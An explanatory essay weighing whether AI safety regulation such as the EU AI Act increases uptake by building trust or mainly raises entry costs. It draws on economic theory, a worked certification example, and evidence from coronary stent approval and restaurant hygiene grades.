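# Does safety regulation increase adoption of AI systems or merely raise entry costs?

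## The two arguments and how they can be tested

AI safety regulation legally requires firms to test, document or restrict the AI systems they sell, or to publish information about them. The broadest such law so far is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Governments defend these rules primarily as protection against accidents, discrimination and misuse. They also make a commercial case, the trust-for-uptake argument, which holds that people will use a technology more when safety rules give them reason to trust it. Critics respond with the entry-cost argument that safety rules mainly raise the cost of entering a market and so protect the firms already in it.

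Economists have made similar arguments about drug approval, trucking licences and bank rules since at least the 1970s. Legislators often change such rules in one place but not another, so researchers can compare what buyers and sellers did afterwards in each.

### Why trust might bring users

The fullest official version of the trust-for-uptake argument is the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which preceded the AI Act. The Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake". It proposed an "ecosystem of trust" in which binding rules, above all for high-risk uses, would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and give companies legal certainty. Legal certainty tends to be overlooked in the debate. A hospital may put off buying a diagnostic tool because its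 lawyers cannot work out who is liable when the tool errs, and a clear rule could settle that question without changing how anyone feels about AI.

The Act kept this aim in *Article 1* (European Commission), which includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in the Act's purpose, alongside a high level of protection. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission says more flatly that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they restated the uptake aim in the opening paragraph and conceded in the next that delays in standards and national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

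For a safety rule to raise use by way of trust, several things have to hold at once:

- The rule makes products safer, or at least removes the worst of them.
- Buyers notice that it has done so.
- Buyers believe it.
- Distrust was what kept them from buying, and not the price, or a lack of skilled staff, or having no use for the product.

The White Paper offers little on the last of these. It cites lack of investment and skills in the same sentence as lack of trust as barriers to adoption, and a safety rule does not help a firm that has no one able to run the software.

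Greater safety differs from the other items on the list because use can rise without it. Buyers will buy more, at least for a while, if they trust a certification that does nothing for safety, and they won't buy more because of an excellent rule they have never heard of. So a rise in use is weak evidence that a rule has made anything safer. Over a longer period, use probably follows safety more closely. *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, supported the Commission's plan partly because accidents and misuse could undermine the trust that the industry needs to flourish.

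How far law can change trust is a separate question. *Regulating for trust* (Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues, 2024) draws on research about automation to identify 16 factors that affect trust in AI, and assesses how much regulation could change each one. It describes rules about which tasks AI may perform as fairly promising, and measures to make people aware of their own tendency to over-rely on machines as much less so.

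*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) makes the sharpest objection to the Commission's version. Working from the 2021 draft, it argues that the Commission treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. Under the draft, high-risk systems go through a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements) before sale, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Technical experts make that judgement, and for many high-risk systems they work for the developer. Citizens may see the risks quite differently, and so may not trust the system. The paper also argues that trustworthiness requires continuing controls, communication and accountability, which a single assessment before launch cannot provide.

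Surveys show that trust in institutions and acceptance of technological risk go together, but researchers have not settled which causes which. If trust in regulators leads people to accept a risk, then people must trust the AI Act itself before it can increase uptake. If acceptance comes first, the track record of AI systems will matter more than the Act. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* also objects that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. Without such a goal, officials have no target against which to check the claim that regulation increases uptake.

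This objection weakens the steps where buyers notice and believe, but it does not show that the rule leaves use unchanged. Laux and colleagues considered only AI in public services, where citizens often cannot refuse the system, so uptake there depends little on persuading buyers. By contrast, an expert's finding that the remaining risk is acceptable may be exactly what a bank's purchasing department wants.

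### Why rules might keep firms out

The entry-cost argument usually goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry would rather have limits on entry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms until each one's share of the money is small, while limits on entry keep the gain among existing firms. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and would-be carriers still filed more than 5,000 applications a year.

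In Stigler's examples, an authority could refuse a permit. A safety rule excludes no firm that meets it, so his examples carry over to AI only if meeting the rule is expensive, and more expensive for some firms than for others. Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, makes the milder argument that rules can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, as summarised in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small innovator. Similarly, the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs drove out many smaller banks.

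In the entry-cost argument, the harm comes from fixed compliance costs, which do not depend on how many customers a firm has. A safety file that costs 300,000 euros works out to 30 cents per user for a firm with a million users and 30 euros per user for a firm with ten thousand.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, applied this reasoning to European technology law in his 2024 report on competitiveness. In a passage quoted in Patrick Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, he counted around 100 technology-focused laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and cited the AI Act's extra requirements for models above a computing-power threshold as one example. He concluded that, as a result, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and young firms may decide not to operate there. This inference is plausible given the size of the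 burden, but the passage doesn't include a count of firms that stayed away.

*The Regulation of Entry*, by Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), is the standard cross-country count of the official steps needed to start an ordinary company. It covers 85 countries in 1999. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. The average was about 10 procedures and 47 business days, at an official cost of 47 percent of a year's income per head. If governments screen new firms to protect the public, countries with stricter screening should have better products. Djankov and colleagues found that these countries did not do better on product quality, pollution, health or competition, and that they had much more corruption and larger unofficial economies.

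Critics of regulation draw stronger conclusions from this result than it supports. The study's standard firm was exempt from industry-specific requirements, the category that contains safety rules. The study also compared countries in a single year, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of whatever led a country to adopt them. It raises the possibility that heavy regulation reflects serious market failures and weak courts. It also concluded that the main beneficiaries were officials, who could collect bribes, and that the industry insiders in Stigler's theory were less likely to have benefited.

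The politics of regulation also complicates the argument that it protects incumbents. Stigler observed that small firms often benefit more from regulation than their size would suggest. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The AI Act also includes support measures for small firms and start-ups. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) advise suspicion when large incumbents call for deregulation that smaller and younger firms oppose. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind that paper. If safety rules always sheltered incumbents, incumbents would have little reason to fight them. Meyers and de Streel accept that regulation can both increase adoption by making products seem safer and raise barriers to entry,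 and they think the balance depends on how legislators design the rule.

### What buyers cannot see

Both mechanisms are easier to understand with a model of how an unregulated market can fail. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic one. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers lower their bids further.

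In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners with *x* below *p* will sell. The average car on sale then has quality *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. The lemons problem therefore shrinks the market as well as lowering its quality, which gives the trust-for-uptake argument a basis in economics. If buyers have stayed out because they can't judge quality, a rule that gives them this information can bring them back.

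Akerlof wrote that government intervention may help everyone, or that private institutions may emerge to vouch for quality. But he also warned that such institutions are large by nature, so "concentrations of power" can follow.

Much of AI is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot fully judge its quality even after using it, whereas a car's owner eventually learns what the car is like. The Commission gives the example of a hiring decision, where it is often impossible to find out why a system rejected an applicant and therefore whether the rejection was unfair. Rare failures are also hard to judge from experience, because someone who has used a tool for a year without harm has learned very little about a fault that affects one user in ten thousand. Experience and reputation put little pressure on sellers to maintain quality in such markets, which strengthens the case for outside checks,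 but buyers also cannot easily tell whether those checks are any good.

Legislators can choose between several kinds of rule, which differ in what buyers need to know and do. Under certification, a third party states that a product or seller meets a standard. Uncertified products may stay on sale, so the buyer has to recognise the certificate and care about it. A minimum standard bars products below a set quality. The buyer then doesn't need to compare products, provided she knows the rule exists and expects someone to enforce it, but she loses the option of a cheap product whose faults she would have accepted. A disclosure rule makes sellers publish information about quality or risk but bars nothing. It is often the least burdensome of the three for sellers, and it depends most on buyers reading and understanding the information. Meyers and de Streel think such softer rules can help where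 customers may value certified reliability over a lower price.

Real laws mix the types. The AI Act bans some practices, sets minimum requirements for high-risk systems and adds transparency duties for certain others. High-risk systems that conform carry the CE mark, which *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats as a kind of shortcut that users can rely on because regulators oversee the process behind it. But when the developer does the assessment itself, the mark is not certification in the strict sense, because no third party has attested that the system conforms.

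### A worked example

Suppose a safe product is worth 100 euros to a user and costs 70 to supply. An unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of the products are safe, and buyers cannot tell which. A buyer will pay at most the average value, (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 euros. Safe suppliers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers realize that only unsafe products remain and offer no more than 20 euros.

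Now a trusted certifier offers to test products for a fixed 300,000 euros. A certified firm can charge 100 euros and earns 30 euros per user, so it needs 300,000 / 30 = 10,000 users to recover the fee. If 30,000 people want the product, at most three certified firms can recover it. At a fee of 600,000 euros, each firm needs 20,000 users, so only one can. Above 900,000 euros, no firm can recover the fee and the safe product stays off the market.

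Three is also the maximum number of firms, because it assumes that each charges the full 100 euros. If firms competed on price, they would earn less per user and each would need more users, so the market would have room for fewer of them. A cheap uncertified rival would have a similar effect.

| Certificate fee (euros) | Price (euros) | Users each firm needs | Most firms the market can hold | Concentration if they share it equally |
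|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 3 | 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 90 | 15,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 85 | 20,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 600,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 33,334 | 0 | none |

The last column shows concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, in percent. Three firms with a third each give 3 × 33.33², or about 3,333, and a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. If ten equal suppliers of the unsafe product had shared the market before, the figure would have been 1,000.

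So the certificate increases use of the safe product from zero to 30,000 people, but it also reduces the number of suppliers from many to three or fewer. Both the trust-for-uptake argument and the entry-cost argument are true here. They are about different quantities, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. But the example does contradict the claim that safety rules merely raise entry costs, because the certificate also increases use.

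Some of the 30,000 may already have been using the unsafe product, in which case the total number of users would rise by less, or not at all, even though people had moved to something better. Use can also rise without a net benefit. With three firms, the fees total 900,000 euros, which equals the whole gain from supplying 30,000 people, at 30 euros each. The fee crowds out suppliers because it is fixed. A charge of 10 euros per user would raise 300,000 euros from the same market without limiting the number of suppliers.

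### Measuring what a rule did

Researchers cannot directly observe the values and costs in a real market, so they have to infer a rule's effect from what changed. A before-and-after comparison is misleading when a technology is spreading anyway. Researchers usually correct for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to the rule with the change in a group that is not. Suppose 20 percent of firms in one country use a certain kind of software before a safety rule and 30 percent use it afterward, while in a neighbouring country without the rule the share rises from 18 to 25 percent. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full increase of 10 percentage points to the rule. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbouring country's increase of 7 points, which gives an estimated effect of (30 − 20) − (25 − 18) = 3 percentage points.

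The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so before the rule, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The method also needs a comparison group that the rule does not affect, which may be hard to find for AI. Firms that sell worldwide often apply European rules everywhere to avoid running two versions of a product, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect, which Meyers and de Streel discuss. The neighbouring country then gets the safer product too, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero even if the rule worked.

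Because the two arguments concern different quantities, a test has to follow three outcomes:

- **Use:** how many people or firms take up the product, and where possible which version of it.
- **Entry:** how many new suppliers or products arrive, set against those that leave.
- **Concentration:** how the market divides among the suppliers that remain.

Entry and concentration can move independently. Fifty firms with 0.1 percent of the market each add only half a point to a concentration index that runs to 10,000, so their exit affects the index mainly through the customers that the remaining firms pick up. Firms bear compliance costs when a rule applies, or earlier if they prepare for it, while buyers may need years to learn that a certificate is meaningful. A study that stops after twelve months will therefore tend to capture the cost but miss part of the gain in trust. It will also miss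 some of the harm to entry, because companies that were never founded do not appear in the data.

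## Coronary stents under stricter and looser approval

A coronary stent is a small metal mesh tube that a cardiologist places in a narrowed heart artery to hold it open. For two decades the United States and the European Union approved stents under very different rules, while some manufacturers sold the same stents in both places. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to measure how much extra testing delayed products or kept them off the market, and what doctors gained from it.

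Grennan and Town's data cover 2004 to 2013 and come from 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. For each month, the data show which stents a hospital used, the prices it paid, and how many patients had an angiography, the examination that comes before any stent. Grennan and Town could therefore count the patients who might have received a stent but did not, which is necessary for studying uptake.

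### Two laws with different histories

The United States and the EU both put stents in Class III, the highest risk class. American law requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. For this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants randomised trials, which involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. Under the EU's 1993 directive, a maker had to show safety and basic performance, and a smaller, cheaper trial was usually enough. The EU left approval to "notified bodies", private organisations that national authorities designate and audit. More than 70 were active, and a maker could choose any that covered its type of device.

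Both systems set a minimum standard, since no stent could be sold without approval. The American system also required makers to produce a great deal of information about how well their stents worked.

The comparison works as a natural experiment only if neither region chose its rules with stents in mind. Grennan and Town trace the difference to politics. Congress passed the American law in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured several thousand women. European legislators wrote theirs after a long and frustrating attempt to harmonise food and drug rules. They wanted to avoid detailed government approval, and they took the same approach to toys and pressure vessels. Both laws are older than the first American stent, which went on sale in 1994.

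### More stents in Europe, more evidence in America

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Stents in use at an average hospital | 5 | 8 |
| Manufacturers in the market | 4 | 21 |
| Different stents on sale at some point, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
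| Median length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Of the stents on sale in the EU, 81 percent never reached the United States, and these made up 23 percent of the stents European hospitals used. When a stent reached both markets, American doctors got it 10 months later on average. The lag was 17 months for drug-eluting stents, a more advanced type with a coating that limits scar tissue. Larger trials take longer mainly because they need more time to recruit patients.

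These figures strongly support the entry-cost argument, but the rules do not explain the whole gap. Grennan and Town ran the same comparison on angioplasty balloons, which the two regions regulate similarly, and again found more entry in Europe, though the difference was smaller and there was no lag. Some European makers presumably had no American sales force. The gap is also smaller within hospitals, where American doctors used five different stents and European doctors used eight.

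Grennan and Town report similar rates of heart disease, angiography and stenting in the two regions, although the United States had less than a third as many stent products. Prices and willingness to pay for new technology were both higher in the United States. It also had only four manufacturers, compared with 21 in the other region, which may have contributed to the higher prices.

### What American trials did to use in Europe

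None of this shows whether doctors valued the extra evidence. To test that, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents within the EU. Every stent in their sample that the FDA eventually approved had gone on sale in Europe first, so European cardiologists were already using it during its American trial and could hear interim results at large annual conferences. Other stents were available to the same hospitals but went through no American trial. The two groups shared the same doctors and health systems but differed in how much new information was arriving about them.

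For each stent and month, Grennan and Town divided the share of angiography patients who received that stent by the share who received no stent, then took the natural logarithm. They tracked this measure for each stent over its first 24 months on sale.

| Stents on sale in the EU | Log use, month 1 | Log use, month 24 | Change | Spread, month 1 | Spread, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an American trial | −4.69 | −3.69 | +1.00 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
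| Not in one | −7.01 | −6.57 | +0.44 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

A rise of 1.00 on this scale means that use relative to "no stent" was multiplied by about 2.7 (*e* to the power of 1.00), compared with about 1.6 for the other group. The spread is a standard deviation that measures how far stents of the same age differed from their own average use. It fell by more than half for stents in American trials and only slightly for the rest.

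Grennan and Town interpret this as learning. A cautious doctor is less willing to use a stent when its results are uncertain. As trial results come in, this reluctance fades and average use rises. Use also becomes steadier, because each further result changes doctors' opinions less than the one before. But bad results can reduce use. CoStar, a new type of stent that Johnson & Johnson had acquired, looked promising in small early studies. The full American trial then showed that it was less effective than existing stents, which the manufacturer apparently had not known either, and its share of the European market fell sharply.

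The statistical support is weaker than it appears in the summary. Grennan and Town describe use of the untested group as flat, but their estimates show it rising somewhat. The difference-in-differences is 1.00 − 0.44 = 0.56, with a standard error of 0.34, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 1.2. The difference in the change in spread is even less certain. So the case for learning depends on several patterns all being consistent with it, and on how poorly the alternative explanations fit those patterns.

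When the same stents later went on sale in the United States, with the trial finished, their use was level from the start. Use of the balloons, which needed no such trials, showed no sign of learning in either region. These findings count against two alternative explanations: that new stents take time to spread, and that makers who run American trials are better at marketing.

Another possible explanation is that doctors learned from using the stents. Stents in American trials started out about ten times as popular as the others, so doctors had more experience with them. When Grennan and Town kept only stents with similar initial use, the pattern stayed essentially the same.

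The evidence doesn't fit a third explanation, signalling, in which doctors learned nothing from the results but inferred that a firm willing to pay for a big trial must have a good product. If so, the bottom of the distribution should have emptied out as doctors stopped suspecting these stents of being poor, but the upper and lower quarters moved towards the middle about equally. Makers also did not pick the more uncertain stents for trials, since the spread at launch was similar in both groups.

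### How much testing was worth its cost

To put a value on the information, Grennan and Town built a model of the doctor's choice. A stent's value to the doctor is its expected quality, minus a penalty for uncertainty, minus a term for price, plus individual taste. The penalty is (*ρ*/2)*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the doctor's beliefs about quality and *ρ* measures aversion to risk. Evidence reduces the variance according to

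1/*σ*² = 1/0.31² + 18.79 + 1.61*T*

The first term reflects how much new stents vary in quality, the second is the information from the EU's required testing, and *T* is the number of additional months of American-style trial. With no additional trial, *σ* is 0.19. It falls to 0.14 after 12 months and only to 0.12 after 24. The EU's testing provided as much information as almost a year of American-style trial (18.79 / 1.61 ≈ 11.7 months).

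| Testing before sale | Angiography patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall of the chosen stent against expectations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| EU requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| EU requirements plus 12 months | 27.9% | $348 |
| EU requirements plus 24 months | 29.7% | $252 |

These figures quantify the argument that regulation increases uptake by building trust. In this calculation, basic testing nearly doubles use, and another year of testing adds about four percentage points. But the calculation holds prices and the range of stents fixed, so it leaves out the costs of regulation. The first row is also an extrapolation, because neither region allowed untested stents on the market.

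Grennan and Town then added the costs of longer trials. Each extra month delays a stent by a month and costs its maker $1.6 million, according to an industry survey. They could not fully model competition between makers, so they calculated two extreme cases. In one, makers decide whether to enter as if trials were free. In the other, each maker faces the full cost and expects its rivals to enter regardless. With trials 12 months longer than the EU required, 76 new stents enter over ten years in the first case and 32 in the second.

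Consumer surplus, the value to patients beyond what the stents cost, is highest when trials run 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required, at 5.2 to 6.7 percent above the EU baseline. Total surplus, which also counts makers' profits, peaks at the same length, with a gain of 3.9 to 6.3 percent. American practice was close to this length. Longer trials tend to drive out the weaker stents first, so patients lose little. A rule can therefore keep out a large share of new products and still leave users better off.

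Makers would probably not have run such trials on their own, because the added profit often falls short of the cost of testing.

The result depends heavily on the numbers used. If trials cost twice as much, the best length for patients in the second case falls to 9 months beyond the EU requirement, and at five times the cost the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. Hardly any extra testing would be worthwhile if new stents varied half as much in quality, or if a trial produced a fifth as much information per month. Sam Peltzman reached the opposite conclusion about the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove efficacy, finding that it had lowered welfare. Grennan and Town point out that he studied a different product in a different period.

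Having fewer products can also harm patients. The average quality of new stents in Europe did not rise between 2004 and 2013, but patients gained because the number of available stents grew from 38 to 55, a gain Grennan and Town value at 9.6 percent. Much of the benefit of variety comes from niche products, such as stents for small or branching arteries, which have the fewest users over whom to spread a fixed compliance cost.

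### Europe's use of other people's tests

European hospitals learned about stents from trials the EU did not require. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had cut its testing to the EU level, total surplus in the EU would have fallen by 6.4 percent. Accounting for this free information reduces their estimate of the EU's gain from stricter rules to between 1.0 and 2.7 percent, and the lower figure is not distinguishable from zero.

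So the looser system performed as well as it did partly because a stricter one existed elsewhere. A government that loosens its rules because of Europe's 39 stents may not get the same result, particularly if its own rules generate the evidence. The spillover also complicates measurement, much as the Brussels Effect does, because a published result affected a market the rule did not cover, without any change to the product.

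### Learning after the sale

As a compromise, regulators could approve products early and collect results while people use them, which they call post-market surveillance. This could give patients both quick access and good information. But Grennan and Town estimate that European doctors learned practically nothing this way from 2004 to 2013. Hospitals used the stents, but nobody systematically linked each stent to what later happened to the patient.

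If data from stents in use were as informative as a clinical trial and cost nothing extra, makers would need no trials beyond the EU's basic ones, and total surplus would rise by up to 18 percent compared with no learning from use. For the United States, with about 640,000 stent procedures a year worth roughly 5,000 dollars each, the gain would be at most 0.18 × 640,000 × 5,000 = 576 million dollars a year. This is an upper limit because doctors do not assign stents at random, so differences in outcome may reflect differences between patients, although wide use can reveal rare failures that a trial misses. The less informative the data, the longer the best trial length before sale. Early approval on a promise of later monitoring is worthwhile only if someone sets up and funds the monitoring.

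### How far the stent result travels

The interventional cardiologists who choose stents are unusually good at judging evidence. They are a small group of specialists who follow trials closely, and they gain nothing financially from choosing one brand over another. Grennan and Town warn that their model fits less well where generalists choose the product, because sellers may then know much more than buyers. Few buyers of AI systems have comparable training or comparable trials to read.

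Both regions also required similar engineering and manufacturing checks, so the study measures the value of more evidence on effectiveness for products that had already passed a safety check. It does not measure the effect of removing basic safety rules or the value of a stricter safety standard. It also covers only one product, at a late stage of development, and leaves out stents that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive.

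### Delay and small firms

Approval also takes time, and firms with little money can least afford to wait. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first firm to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA with the firms that followed. The first firms spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval, which implies that the followers spent about 21 months. Stern estimates that the delay accounts for more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for the first firm.

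Small firms seem to respond by letting others go first. The Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers in Stern's study. This is a correlation, and firms short of money may avoid pioneering for other reasons too.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* describes her distinction between uncertainty about the technology and uncertainty, caused by a lack of guidance, about what an application should contain. If the second kind causes most of the delay, a regulator can shorten it by publishing clear requirements, without reducing safety.

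Evidence from looser regulation also suggests that strict approval rules limit entry. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA moved established types of device to a lighter class of regulation and left other types alone. More firms entered, and prices fell for the procedures that used the devices. Innovation rose most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. According to a Cato Institute brief on the research, deregulation can also improve product safety. These findings are compatible with the stent study because the FDA had years of experience with the devices it reclassified, and in Grennan and Town's model extra testing has little value when quality is no longer very uncertain.

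### Europe's stricter regulation and its revision

The EU has since moved towards the American approach. After a series of safety crises, its 2017 Medical Device Regulation replaced the old directives and required more clinical evidence. In a summary of their work for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town called the new clinical requirements "a step in the right direction", at least for stents.

The regulation covers far more than stents, including low-risk products and medical software, some of which uses AI. It took effect in 2021, and legislators have since extended the transition to 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. According to MedTech Dive, people worried early on about a lack of notified bodies to do the assessments. The EU had designated 51 by October 2025.

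The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that the new rules had strengthened safety requirements and oversight but reduced the availability of devices. It also found that compliance costs were disproportionate and fell hardest on small firms and makers of niche devices. These findings largely fit the entry-cost argument, but the Commission acknowledged gaps in the data and in its ability to quantify costs and benefits. The pandemic and the slow start of the new system also make it hard to say how much the standard itself contributed. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a Czech study, expects some small firms to move to non-medical products while larger ones adapt.

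Some of the regulatory burden appears to produce no information. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, cites an industry survey in which the median time from application to certificate was 19 to 22 months. A substantial share of that time went on preliminary review and issuing the certificate, neither of which involves technical assessment. Firms chose whether to respond to the survey, and nobody audited their figures. Notified bodies must publish their own figures from 2028. In the stent study, the benefit came entirely from what doctors learned during the extra months of trials, so time spent waiting in a queue delays a device as a longer trial would, but without that benefit.

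In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists reusable surgical instruments and software among the products that would move to lower risk classes, where some would no longer need a notified body. The Commission expects the changes to save 3.3 billion euros a year, according to the German research association TMF. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. EU health ministers agreed their own position on 8 December 2026, the Cypriot news site Sigmalive reported in *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and ministers must agree on a common text before any of it becomes law.

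## Seller badges, restaurant grades and professional licences

Diners responded to hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and shoppers on the online marketplace eBay responded to the badges it gives reliable sellers, but people hiring for home repairs paid little attention to the licences that American states require in many trades. These cases are better evidence than the stent study of whether consumers would act on a certificate, because cardiologists choosing stents follow clinical trials, while people choosing a restaurant, a second-hand camera or a plumber usually have a few minutes and no training.

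### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county passed an ordinance that put inspection results on cards in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors gave an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The card showed the score itself if it was below 70. The same inspectors had visited restaurants for years and could already close the worst of them, so the ordinance added a disclosure rule to an existing minimum standard. It added almost no fixed compliance cost. An owner unhappy with a grade could pay $161 for another inspection.

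Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants received their first card months after others. Those still waiting served as a comparison group for revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for a typical one. It rose by 0.7 percent at B restaurants and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants.

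Part of the A restaurants' gain may have come from competitors that were still waiting for a card, but there are also signs that people ate out more overall. Restaurant prices in the area fell relative to other regions and restaurant employment rose, so Jin and Leslie infer that total output increased. They call the price evidence merely suggestive, and the price index also covers two neighbouring counties. If the inference is right, this is a fairly clear example of regulation increasing uptake by building trust, because the rule did little except add information.

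Cities within the county could decide whether to make posting compulsory. Where posting was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3 percent, and the results for B and C restaurants were statistically indistinguishable from those for A restaurants. Jin and Leslie suspect that news coverage had led diners to believe that posting was compulsory everywhere. Diners would then have assumed that a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected, so a B restaurant could hide its grade by not posting it.

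Where customers see a grade also affects how they respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to those with higher scores. A warning message shown only for the low scorers reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent.

Los Angeles restaurants responded too, and their average inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, when posting became compulsory. The estimate barely changed when Jin and Leslie left out restaurants that had apparently closed, so most of the rise came from existing restaurants rather than from bad ones closing. But some of the rise did not reflect real improvement. After the cards were introduced, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when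 a restaurant was a point short of an A. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, the law professor Daniel Ho concluded that New York's grades were unreliable because its inspectors differed so much from one another.

### The disputed fall in food poisoning

Jin and Leslie's most famous result was that compulsory grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent. In the raw figures for 1998, these admissions fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20 percent result in 61 percent of the debates it identified.

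Ho and colleagues had planned to build on the result in a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. When they extended the Californian hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added reports of illness from doctors and laboratories, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source was apparently a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, followed almost the same path as Los Angeles:

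| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Because the original model compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, the end of the outbreak appeared as an effect of the grade cards. Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of the same size, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

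The model also relied on the false assumption that, outside Los Angeles, other digestive illnesses, which it used as a second comparison, followed the same trend as food-borne ones. They were rising while food-borne illness was falling. With this corrected, and with the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades is zero, with a standard error of 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. The 95 percent interval runs from about 18 percent fewer admissions to 22 percent more, so a real benefit is still possible. Los Angeles had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year, and a single outbreak can distort a count that small.

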